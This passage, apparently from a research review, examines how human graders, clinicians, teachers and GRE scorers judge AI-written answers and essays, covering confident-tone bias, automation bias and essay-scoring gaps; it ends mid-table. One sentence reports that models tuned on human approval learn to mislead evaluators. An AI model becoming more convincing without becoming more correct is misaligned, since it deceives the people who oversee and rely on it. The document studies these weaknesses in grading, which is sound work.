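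Employers quickly learned to discount the letters, though nobody had trained them to. A letter three points better had raised an applicant's chance of getting the job by 30% to 40%. That advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after the platform introduced its own tool. But in 2024 employers still valued a better letter more than half as much as before, although it no longer predicted a five-star result. They may have been slow to stop relying on letters, or the letters may have contained information that star ratings don't capture.

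This is strong evidence that a cue can lose its validity once AI makes it easy to produce, but the cue employers cared about was a sign that the applicant had read the job description, not polish. Four of the nine criteria were general ones, including correct English and a professional tone, and employers put no detectable value on these even before ChatGPT.

Other studies of applications show that AI's effect depends on the setting. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that access to the Freelancer.com tool raised applicants' chances of a callback and improved weaker writers' letters most. *Labor market signals* (2026) also finds the largest improvement among weaker applicants, but no increase in interviews, because AI mainly improved standardised passages that matter less to recruiters. It also reports that recruiters valued good human-written letters more when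 they learned that applicants were using AI. In Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Bo Cowgill discusses a forthcoming paper and argues that AI blurs the difference between strong and weak candidates under some conditions and sharpens it under others.

### Why this does not settle how trained graders behave

The relationship between a cue and quality can change within a year or two, so graders trained on anchor responses from before 2023 may learn relationships that no longer hold. A programme could check for this by correlating experts' verdicts on AI responses with features such as vocabulary or tone.

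But the people in these studies were not trained graders. The employers had no rubric or anchors, and none of the studies compares reviewers with and without calibration sessions. Their adjustment to AI could mean that trained graders would adjust too. It could equally mean that people adapt more easily when they haven't been trained to apply a fixed standard, or when they bear the consequences of a bad choice, as an employer does.

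The papers also differ from the work that graders of AI systems see. Kusumegi and colleagues identified abstracts that AI had helped to write, usually for research that people had done. When an AI system also designs the experiment or constructs the proof, it may make different kinds of errors, and the writing style may relate differently to those errors.

The main difficulty is that style and substance vary together in real papers. Larger archives would not solve this, and separating the two requires an experiment such as the rewriting test.

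## Experiments on confident tone and fluent style

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how confident answers sounded. Crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, reported fewer factual errors in the more confident answers. Studies show that experts such as doctors also miss many errors in AI answers, but it is less clear that style is the reason.

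### Confident answers and crowdworkers

Hosking and colleagues had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the model to respond authoritatively, as if it knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if it didn't. Two other instructions asked for complex language or language suited to a child. Crowdworkers saw only the 1,500 answers. One group marked each answer for seven types of error, another scored its overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and how complex it was.

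The instructions might have changed how many errors the models really made, so the three researchers also annotated 300 examples for each error type as a reference. The last column below divides the crowdworkers' rate by the researchers' rate. This ratio is a best case because it assumes that every error the crowdworkers reported was real.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found one | Largest share of errors crowdworkers can have caught |
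|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Crowdworkers reported three times as many factual errors in hesitant answers as in assertive ones, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers' rates are rough because they come from about 60 answers per version. Complex language barely changed how many factual errors crowdworkers reported, so a confident tone and difficult vocabulary should count as separate cues.

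The hidden instructions changed what the answers said as well as how they said it, so this was not a clean version of the rewriting test. Hesitant answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims. The cautious instruction also raised the model's refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the comparison. The published rates can't be converted to d′ because they don't show which answers the crowdworkers flagged. Crowdworkers may have become worse at telling true from false when the tone was confident, or they may have been more lenient with every confident answer.

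The workers also had little time to check the answers. They were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned only £0.60 per pair of answers. Median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. Tone probably matters most when graders work that fast.

### A bad first impression spreads

An earlier part of the study, with 900 outputs, checked whether crowdworkers were paying attention. The researchers sometimes replaced an answer with one the same model had written for a different request, so a request for a news summary might have a description of a kettle beneath it. Crowdworkers rated the mismatched answer below the other answer on the screen more than 97% of the time, so most of them were clearly reading.

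Pairing an answer with the wrong request makes it irrelevant but doesn't make it less accurate. Crowdworkers still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in mismatched answers, even though they had been instructed to pass correct but irrelevant information on factuality. Hosking and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers quickly decided an answer was bad and then expected to find errors in it. This is a negative halo effect. A good first impression could similarly lead crowdworkers to miss errors, but the check didn't test that.

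In the experiment on tone, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, and complexity had a correlation of 0.53. The direction of causation is uncertain, since good answers may also sound more assured. These correlations matter because developers use such scores to train their systems. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that models tuned on human approval can become more convincing without becoming more correct.

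People's expectations of a system also affect their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) told 162 crowdworkers what model they were about to use, either describing it accurately or presenting it as stronger or weaker than it was. After three tasks, people who expected a stronger model still thought better of it than people who expected a weaker one. The quality of the work they produced with it depended only on which model they actually used.

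All of this evidence comes from crowdworkers, who had no anchor responses or calibration sessions. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, several examples and a knowledgeable, trained group of annotators might reduce the halo effect. These measures are close to conventional grader training, but the researchers did not test them.

### Doctors checking drafts with planted errors

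Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians removed the errors before "sending" the replies. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each flawed draft, and only one addressed the errors in all four. In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

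These are poor results for people reading about their own field. The doctors caught a third of the errors, but this doesn't show that they are better than crowdworkers, because the errors and the tasks were quite different. The summary also doesn't report how often the doctors altered sound drafts, so we don't know how well they could tell flawed drafts from sound ones. Most importantly, they did not review the same errors in a colleague's draft or in clumsier prose, where they might have missed just as many.

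Doctors may rely on such drafts less in real clinics. In the live pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians used few of the AI drafts, and nearly all of them needed editing before sending. But a doctor can edit a draft for tone or length and still leave a wrong dose in it.

Properly checking an AI draft can also use up the time the draft was meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, in which researchers concluded that editing an AI reply may take longer than writing one. Sarah Preum, who co-led the study, says that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one". If she is right, a busy doctor who uses AI drafts saves time mainly by checking them less.

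### Following AI advice that has no prose

Experts can defer to a machine even without fluent text to persuade them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

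| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A single category has no tone, so style can't explain these errors. The physicians in the primary care simulation may likewise have missed errors because they trusted the source, or because approving a draft is easier than questioning it. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people more likely to accept AI output, but notes that this was "not tested directly in the studies identified".

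Graders may also be more suspicious than these radiologists, because a grader's whole task is to assess the answer, whereas the radiologists were diagnosing a patient with an AI suggestion at hand.

### Does the form of an answer matter to doctors?

One randomised experiment varied the form of written AI answers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose the same 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4. The first kind gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second gave a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, and the third gave step-by-step reasoning leading to a single diagnosis.

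| Kind of answer | Average length | Cases GPT-4 got wrong | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 63 words | 5 of 20 | 31% | +5.0 points |
| Ranked list | 209 words | 7 of 20 | 80% | +2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 4 of 20 | 30% | +12.2 points |

The fourth column covers cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong. For the ranked list, it counts only the first entry. Only the improvement from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

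Radiologists accepted wrong answers far more often when they were presented as a ranked list than as step-by-step reasoning. Both formats were long, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. A ranked list resembles the way doctors set out possible diagnoses, which may have made it look more careful than it was. Step-by-step reasoning gives a radiologist something to check, so a wrong step can expose a wrong conclusion.

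The evidence for that explanation is thin. GPT-4 made only four to seven errors in each format, and not always on the same cases. Some radiologists would have reached the same wrong diagnosis unaided. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm either.

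References may be more persuasive than length. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI answer and its cited sources. The physicians also judged whether each source supported the answer, and were instructed to do so regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% after seeing the AI answers. The interesting cases are those where the physician and the AI disagreed and one of them was right.

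| | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was right and resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Physician was wrong and did not adopt correct advice | 28 of 121 (23%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| d′, counting resistance as a flag | 0.34 | 0.99 |

When a source seemed to support the AI, physicians became far more willing to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. They also seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad, but there were so few cases that the drop in d′, which measures this ability, could be due to chance.

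Relying on the sources was reasonable. By the majority verdict of the physicians who rated each question, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when at least one source supported its answer and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But this reliance led to errors when a wrong answer came with a relevant-looking source. Graders who learn from human anchors to trust well-sourced work could make the same mistake, even when all the references are real.

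But Chanda and colleagues did not assign supporting sources at random. Questions with misleading sources may have been harder. A physician who already had doubts may also have read the source more generously, in which case the change of mind came first.

### What doctors prefer when nobody checks the answers

Preference studies provide more data on length and formatting but less on errors. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians, who asked their own questions and chose between answers from two randomly selected models. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the rest. When the analysis controlled for other style features and each model's overall strength, length no longer predicted the clinicians' choices, but bold text and lists still did.

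Clinicians gave reasons for only 153 of their choices. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. The clinicians may still have valued accuracy more, because two accurate answers can differ only in how much they explain. Adjusting for style left the ranking of the models almost unchanged (ratings with and without the adjustment correlated at 0.96). Style may therefore matter more in a single comparison than in a ranking built from many.

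Wu and colleagues had no independent measure of correctness, so they could not tell whether clinicians chose well-formatted answers because of the format or because the answers were better. A study described in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* has a similar problem. Licensed health professionals preferred a chatbot's replies to doctors' in 78.6% of evaluations, but the chatbot's replies were much longer.

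### Expertise and the time it takes to check

Expertise provides some protection against wrong suggestions. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced and inexperienced radiologists did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but their accuracy still fell by almost half. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with incorrect AI output.

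Knowing that AI makes mistakes is not enough either. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received erroneous advice with a control group who received error-free advice. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the control group's diagnostic score was 84.9% and the other group's was 14 percentage points lower. The newsletter attributes the whole difference to using AI, but the good advice may have caused part of it by helping the control group. All the physicians had learned to use AI, so the trial also can't show whether they would have done worse without that training.

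*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify. This suggests that the ability to check a claim quickly protects experts. A specialist may know at once that a dose is wrong, while a generalist would have to look it up. But even a specialist may not be able to check a long proof or an unfamiliar experiment quickly.

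Time pressure should make this worse. The crowdworkers' three minutes and the doctors' crowded inboxes are consistent with that idea, but none of these experiments compared hurried experts with unhurried ones. A grading programme could easily test it by planting the same errors in two batches of AI work and giving graders twice as long for one batch.

Doctors' miss rates also can't be used to estimate those of other professions. A programmer can run code and a lawyer can look up a case, while a doctor answering a message often can't examine the patient. But people who can check an answer may not do so. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human answers 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed the preference partly to the answers'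 wordy, chatty style. Still, 39% is a minority, so style did not overwhelm people's judgment.

### Scoring one criterion at a time

Many rubrics have graders score accuracy, organisation and style separately, partly to stop one from influencing another. The mismatched answers show that graders may still not judge these qualities separately, even when instructed to.

Separate criteria changed what overall scores measured. Some crowdworkers looked for specific errors before giving an overall score, and others gave only the overall score. The first group's overall scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error. Factual errors had little influence on the second group's scores. A checklist can therefore make graders give accuracy more weight, but it can't help with errors they don't notice.

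Experts also find some criteria harder to judge than others. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), clinicians compared AI answers written in the role of a medical professional with answers written in other roles. When they were at least 50% confident in a judgment, they favoured the medical role 77.5% of the time on safety and 59.2% on quality of reasoning. They were also much less confident about reasoning. The answers may have differed less in reasoning than in safety, but the lower confidence suggests that giving reasoning its own line in a rubric won't by itself make it easy to judge.

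Elangovan and colleagues recommend checking each factual claim separately. This is more demanding than grading against a list of criteria, because the grader has to compare every claim with something outside the text. A programme could require graders to record which claims they checked and against what source. It could then compare how often these graders and graders using an ordinary rubric missed planted errors.

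## Blind scoring of AI essays by teachers and trained essay graders

Blind scoring keeps graders from marking an essay down because a chatbot wrote it, or from being generous because a machine could write it at all. Professional GRE graders, schoolteachers and university lecturers have all scored AI essays blind. The essays usually scored respectably, and in two of the studies they outscored students' work. But none of the researchers had an independent measure of how good the essays were, which limits what anyone can conclude about the graders.

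### Ten models and two GRE questions

The graders who worked with Zhong and colleagues at ETS were the most thoroughly trained in any of these studies. The researchers randomly picked two questions from the GRE's public list, one about whether governments should refuse to fund research with unclear consequences and one about whether people must study a society's major cities to understand it. Each of the ten models wrote 100 essays on each question, using the GRE's own instructions plus a request for about 500 words. The graders scored the essays on the normal GRE scale from 0 to 6 without knowing that any of them came from a machine.

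The table compares the human graders' scores with those of e-rater, ETS's scoring program. The last two columns give the share of essays that earned a 5 ("strong") or 6 ("outstanding") on the GRE scale.

| Model | Graders' average | E-rater's average | Difference | 5 or 6 from graders | 5 or 6 from e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 | 61% | 100% |
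| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 | 50.5% | 99.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | 0.58 | 40.5% | 97% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 | 17% | 94.5% |
| Bard | 4.02 | 4.71 | 0.69 | 13% | 71.5% |
| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 | 0.67 | 8% | 54.5% |
| Mistral | 3.85 | 4.53 | 0.68 | 5.5% | 53.5% |
| Koala | 3.79 | 4.45 | 0.66 | 3% | 44% |
| Llama 1 | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 | 0% | 34.5% |

These figures come from the 2024 version of the study. Its e-rater shares of 6s for GPT-4 and Bard seem to have been swapped, so the table switches them back, based on the averages. The team has since published a revised version in *Educational Measurement: Issues and Practice* as *AI‐Generated Essays* (2026). In *AI-assisted Writing* (2026), an account of the published article, team member Hao again reports that e-rater scored the AI essays higher than the graders did.

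The graders and e-rater gave the essays different scores but ranked the ten models in the same order, except that Gemini and GPT-4o swapped the top two places. The graders' scores for those two models differed by only 0.11, which is small enough to be chance. The gap between e-rater's scores and the graders' was also similar for most models. In the lens model's terms, e-rater mostly inflated the level of the scores and left the order of the models intact.

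A testing programme still couldn't correct e-rater by subtracting 0.6 from every AI essay's score. That would overcorrect Gemini's scores and leave Llama 1's more than 1.5 points above the graders' average, so the programme would need to know which model wrote each essay. The averages also don't show whether e-rater and the graders ranked individual essays in the same order. E-rater gave every GPT-4o essay at least a 5, while the graders gave 39% of them a 4 or lower.

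### Why e-rater scored the essays so high

Human graders have read for years before their training, so it is hard to tell how much of their scoring comes from the anchor essays. E-rater is the clearest case of a grader built only on human work, because it can score an AI essay only by using relationships found in human writing.

Hao's explanation is essentially the same as the lens model's. E-rater uses accurate, organised prose as indirect evidence of reasoning, and gives it the same weight in AI essays, where it is a less reliable sign of reasoning.

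Zhong and colleagues compared the AI essays with 200 essays that GRE test-takers wrote on the same two questions in 2021, before chatbots were available. The table below shows some of the features e-rater measured. The first three rows measure errors, so zero is a perfect score. A discourse unit is a stretch of text that serves one purpose, such as stating a main point or supporting it. The study reports these units as logarithms, which are converted here assuming they are natural logarithms.

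| Average per essay | Test-takers | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Llama 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics (punctuation, capitals and so on) | −0.103 | −0.050 | −0.048 | −0.036 |
| Usage (wrong articles, nonstandard verbs) | −0.076 | −0.035 | −0.059 | −0.041 |
| Style (repeated or inappropriate words) | −0.333 | −0.328 | −0.317 | −0.344 |
| Number of discourse units | 8 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Words per discourse unit | 73 | 44 | 46 | 84 |

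The AI essays had far fewer errors of mechanics and usage, but in the 2024 figures, eight of the ten models did worse than the test-takers on style. Hao's statement that AI essays "consistently outperformed" human ones on language features is therefore too general.

E-rater measures development only by the average length of a discourse unit. The test-takers scored higher on it than nine of the ten models, which Zhong and colleagues take as a sign that human writing is strong in structure and coherence. But the tenth model, Llama 1, had the highest development score of all, and the graders put its essays just below the level the GRE calls "seriously flawed", so long units evidently needn't contain developed ideas.

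Under the GRE's rubric, this weakness matters especially near the top of the scale. An essay that earns a 4 supports its position with relevant reasons or examples. To earn a 5, the reasons should be logically sound or the examples well chosen. E-rater doesn't measure logical soundness, so it has to separate 4s from 5s by other features that usually accompany sound logic in students' work. That may be why the two sets of scores differ so much for Llama 3's essays, which e-rater nearly always rated "strong" or better but the graders rarely did.

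E-rater and human graders scored some essays differently even before chatbots existed. In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) investigated notable differences between the average GRE scores that e-rater and humans gave certain demographic groups. They also examined shell text, the ready-made phrasing that some test-takers memorise. A fluent passage that would fit almost any question is somewhat like a weak AI essay, so AI may mostly have enlarged an existing problem.

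However, graders trained on human work sometimes score it higher than AI work. Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023), in *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, trained several kinds of scoring software on human essays only, then used it to score 15,437 human essays and 3,023 essays from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 68 questions. Software built on pretrained language models scored the GPT essays 10% to 15% higher than the human ones on average. Older software that relied on measured features, as e-rater does, scored the human essays considerably higher.

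This result need not contradict the ETS result, because the two teams made different comparisons. Bevilacqua and colleagues compared AI essays with human essays, while Zhong and colleagues compared e-rater with human graders on the same AI essays. A program could score AI essays below students' essays and still score them higher than human graders would. Together, the two studies suggest that the direction of the error depends on which features a program uses. Bevilacqua and colleagues also found that the pretrained models gave particular attention to some words that appeared only in the GPT essays, possibly because their original training included similar text. The models' tendency to score AI writing higher may therefore have come partly from that earlier training and not only from the human essays they learned to score.

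### Were the human graders more accurate?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the graders recognised the essays' shallow meaning and gave them "more accurate" scores than e-rater did. The data don't establish this. Call the score that GPT-4o's essays really deserved Q, the graders' average error h and e-rater's average error e:

graders' average = Q + h = 4.67

e-rater's average = Q + e = 5.32

Subtracting one from the other cancels Q and leaves e − h = 0.65, so the published scores fit each of the following cases equally well. If the essays deserved 4.67, the graders were exactly right. If they deserved 4.2, the graders scored them almost half a point too high and e-rater more than a point too high. If they deserved 5.2, e-rater was nearly right and the graders scored them about half a point too low.

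One defence of the graders, that a GRE score means the score trained graders would award, can't show that training on human work prepared them for AI essays. ETS built e-rater to predict human scores, so under that definition any gap between the two is e-rater's error. This is a reasonable position for a testing company, but it makes the graders accurate whatever scores they give.

The scores of three related models provide better evidence. Vicuna and Koala are versions of Llama 1 that researchers trained further, and all three are the same size. The graders scored Vicuna's essays 2.06 points higher than Llama 1's and Koala's 1.97 points higher, while the differences in e-rater's scores were only 0.51 and 0.41. Further training of this kind usually teaches a model to follow instructions, so Vicuna and Koala should answer the question much better than Llama 1. The graders' scores fit that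 expectation, which is some independent reason to trust them more than e-rater's. But almost any attentive reader would notice that an essay fails to answer its question, so this result provides little reassurance about the scores for GPT-4o's essays, whose faults would be harder to see.

Hao attributes the graders' lower scores to the rubric, which covers reasoning and evidence as well as language. That is plausible, but the graders gave only one overall score per essay, and the researchers didn't test what influenced it. The graders may have checked the arguments, found the prose bland, or guessed that AI wrote it, though nobody had told them AI was involved.

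The study's design may have lowered the scores. Zhong and colleagues measured the similarity among each model's 100 essays on a question, and the newer models' essays tended to be very close in meaning. A grader who has just read several essays making the same points may find the next one unoriginal. In a real exam, a single AI essay among students' essays might seem fresher. Reading order could therefore affect how strictly graders score, and the published scores don't adjust for it.

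Uncertainty about the graders also makes e-rater harder to fix. *AI‐Generated Essays* recommends adding features that capture deeper thinking and recalibrating the weights. Recalibration amounts to relearning the weights in the lens model. If ETS recalibrates e-rater to match graders' scores on AI essays, the program will also learn any mistakes the graders share.

### AI essays beside students' essays

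The 2024 version of Zhong and colleagues' paper doesn't report the graders' scores for the test-takers' essays, so it can't show whether the graders treated AI writing more strictly than human writing. Studies in schools and universities have made that comparison, but with less specialised graders.

*A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, 2023) compared essays on 90 topics from an online forum where students post drafts for feedback. Each topic had one essay by a student, one by GPT-3.5 and one by GPT-4. More than a hundred teachers rated the 270 essays on seven criteria, using a scale from 0 to 6, for a total of 658 ratings. The student essays averaged about 3.7 overall, the GPT-3.5 essays about 4.4 and the GPT-4 essays about 4.7.

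ChatGPT's lead was largest for command of language, at more than a point, and it led by more than half a point for logic and composition. Both leads may be real, since the students were mostly non-native English speakers who had posted their essays to get help. But teachers may instead have rated the logic higher because the English was good, like the halo effect that Hosking and colleagues suspected among crowdworkers. Nobody checked the arguments separately, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

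The University of Reading in England ran a more realistic trial, which Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) describe in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*. They created 33 fictitious students and submitted GPT-4's answers in their names to the unsupervised online exams of five undergraduate psychology modules. The markers didn't know about the trial. On average, the AI answers earned about half a grade boundary more than real students' answers. (A grade boundary separates, for example, an upper second-class mark from a first.) Markers raised no concern about 94% of the AI answers. In a typical module, the AI answers had an 83.4% chance of outscoring the same number of randomly chosen student answers.

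The markers graded as usual, their marks counted for the students, and a single AI answer was surrounded by ordinary student work, so the trial avoids the GRE study's problem of near-identical essays. Its comparison group is less certain because the exam was unsupervised and some students may also have used AI. In the final-year module, the AI answers scored lower than the students' answers. One explanation is that advanced exams demand more abstract reasoning, which GPT-4 handled less well, but one module out of five is not enough evidence to be sure.

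ChatGPT did less well in Stockholm University's *Hello GPT! Goodbye home examination?* (2023), in which teachers from four humanities and social science departments blindly assessed a mixture of student and ChatGPT answers to home examination questions. The share of ChatGPT answers that passed ranged from 37.5% in education to 85.7% in philosophy. These percentages equal three in eight and six in seven, so each department may have assessed only a handful of ChatGPT texts, and the range probably means little.

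The teachers' comments are more useful than the pass rates. They praised the language of the ChatGPT texts and even found them creative, but criticised the argumentation, the use of references and the relevance to the course literature. They seem to have looked beyond the polished language at least some of the time. They were more critical of structural and aesthetic flaws in students' texts, and the researchers identified a pattern of downgrading these texts. Several also suspected that texts by real students came from a chatbot.

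Unlike the GRE graders and the Reading markers, these teachers knew that some of the texts might be AI-generated, and the researchers found that this made them assess differently from usual. A warning that doesn't identify the AI texts can make a grader harder on every text, like the hypothetical grader in the d′ example, who flagged more work without getting better at telling flawed from sound. At Stockholm, the warning seems to have made teachers harder on the students' texts too. How well a study tests ordinary grading therefore depends on whether the researchers hide only which texts are AI-generated or also hide that any are.

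| Study | Graders | Did they know AI texts might be present? | Result for AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE (ETS) | Professional GRE graders | No | Averages from 1.82 to 4.78 out of 6 |
| Reading | University markers in live exams | No | About half a grade boundary above students |
| Stockholm | University teachers | Yes | 37.5% to 85.7% passed, depending on department |

All of these essays came from models that are now at least two years old. Park and Han's 2026 study, *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, is more recent, and its results seem, from the title, to go in the same overall direction as Herbold and colleagues'. But it had only three readers and 24 AI essays, too few to show much about how graders in general have adapted. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) has newer essays on the same two GRE questions, with 400 from each of several models,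 including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5. Hao used them to test software that detects AI text, not to measure the quality of the writing.

### Can a statistical model find a bias towards AI text?

None of these studies estimated graders' severity separately for human and AI text. The severity model used in testing could be extended to do so with one more term:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − τ − δ − β_k − φ

As before, θ is ability, here the quality of the essay, and τ is the grader's general severity. The new term φ is a particular grader's extra severity towards AI text, and is zero for human text. Testing specialists already use similar terms to find graders who are harsher on, say, boys' essays than on girls'.

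Suppose three graders score the same mixture of essays and produce these averages (the numbers are invented):

| Grader | Human essays | AI essays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 4.4 | +0.6 |
| B | 3.5 | 4.1 | +0.6 |
| C | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 |

Grader B is harsher than grader A by the same amount on both human and AI essays, which the ordinary model can handle. Grader C is stricter on AI essays than A and B are, which the extended model would detect. A programme could use this result to choose which graders to retrain, but it would first need to know whether C is too strict or A and B are too lenient.

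Analysts can't answer that question with this model, however many essays the graders score. If every AI essay were half a unit better and every grader's φ were half a unit higher, the right-hand side of the equation would be the same, so the scores would be equally probable. Analysts usually deal with this by assuming that φ averages zero across graders. Here that would mean assuming that the graders as a group are fair to AI writing, which is what the study is supposed to find out. Graders who all learned from the same human anchors could well share a bias, and the estimates of essay quality would then include that bias.

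These studies have too little data to estimate even the differences between graders. That would require each grader to score a good number of both human and AI essays, preferably the same ones as the other graders. Herbold and colleagues' study has only about six ratings per teacher, which is enough to estimate the group's average but far too few to estimate how each teacher treats AI text.

### Using known differences in place of a true score

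A researcher can do without a true score by controlling how two essays differ. In the rewriting test, both versions make the same argument, so they should get the same score for reasoning, however good the argument is. Subtracting one version's score from the other's cancels out the unknown quality Q. This time the cancellation is useful, because it leaves the effect of style.

The GRE essays would be good material for testing whether polish affects how graders judge an argument. By e-rater's measure, the test-takers' essays had about twice as many mechanical errors as GPT-4o's. A researcher could add typical errors to copies of GPT-4o's essays until the rates matched, then have separate groups of graders score the clean and altered copies without knowing that AI was involved. Some fall in the overall score would be legitimate, because the GRE rubric rewards correct language. If the graders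 also scored reasoning separately and that score fell too, polish would be affecting their view of the argument.

The reverse experiment would keep the language and weaken the argument, for example by replacing a sound reason with an irrelevant one of the same length. Graders who follow the reasoning should give lower scores. E-rater's scores should barely change, because the number of errors and the length of the discourse units would stay nearly the same.

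For a 2001 study summarised by the National Council of Teachers of English, ETS researchers Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited writing specialists, linguists and other experts to write essays that would trick the e-rater program into giving scores higher or lower than the essays deserved. Human readers also scored the essays. Each writer knew where the trick was, so the researchers had some information about quality that didn't come from either set of scores, though it was only the writer's opinion. The experts were also trying to fool a program, not human graders. If similar experts wrote AI-like essays to fool human graders, and a scoring programme mixed these into an ordinary session, the graders' mistakes could show which faults their anchor essays had not prepared them to see.

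## When AI responses bunch together on the scale

A scale that separates students well can put nearly everything one model writes on the same point. In the GRE study by Zhong and colleagues, professional graders gave 82.5% of the essays by Llama 3 (8B) a 4, and e-rater gave 98% of GPT-4's essays a 5. The graders' scores for Llama 3's essays had a standard deviation of 0.40. Human scores vary more. ETS reports a standard deviation of 0.87 and a mean of 3.44 for the roughly 926,000 people who took the GRE writing test between July 2021 and June 2024.

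Bunching does little harm when comparing the models' averages. With 200 essays per model, the half-point difference between GPT-4o and Llama 3 is about ten times its standard error. Bunching matters much more when picking the best of several responses from one model, or finding the bad one.

Bunched scores also undermine grader training. The accuracy check in Attali's 2016 experiment had 20 essays and a pass mark of 38 points. If a programme used Llama 3's essays in that check, a trainee who gave every essay a 4 without reading it would earn about 53 points on average. Anchor responses would also be hard to find, because only one of Llama 3's 200 essays earned a 3 and only one earned a 6.

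### Why bunched scores are less reliable

Testing specialists treat each score as a true score plus an error. If the two are unrelated, their variances add up:

Var(observed) = Var(true) + Var(error)

Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from real differences:

reliability = Var(true) / Var(observed) = 1 − Var(error) / Var(observed)

If graders make errors of the same size on two sets of essays, their scores will be less reliable on the set that varies less.

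ETS's *Reliability and Standard Error of Measurement* reports a reliability of 0.77 and a standard error of 0.40 for the GRE writing test, so the error variance is 0.40², or 0.16. The graders' scores for GPT-4o's essays had a variance of 0.36. If the error was the same as for test-takers, the reliability of GPT-4o's scores was 1 − 0.16/0.36, or about 0.56. The scores for Llama 3's essays had a variance of 0.16, so by the same calculation their reliability was about zero, and the difference between a 5 for one essay and a 4 for another would be entirely measurement error.

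That conclusion depends heavily on the error variance, and ETS's figure doesn't quite fit this purpose. ETS calculated it from people who took the test more than once, so it includes real changes in how well a person wrote each time. For someone judging essays, those changes are true differences in quality rather than error. The table shows the results with two other estimates, both based on disagreement between ratings of the same essay.

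| Basis for the error variance | Error variance | Reliability, GPT-4o | Reliability, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
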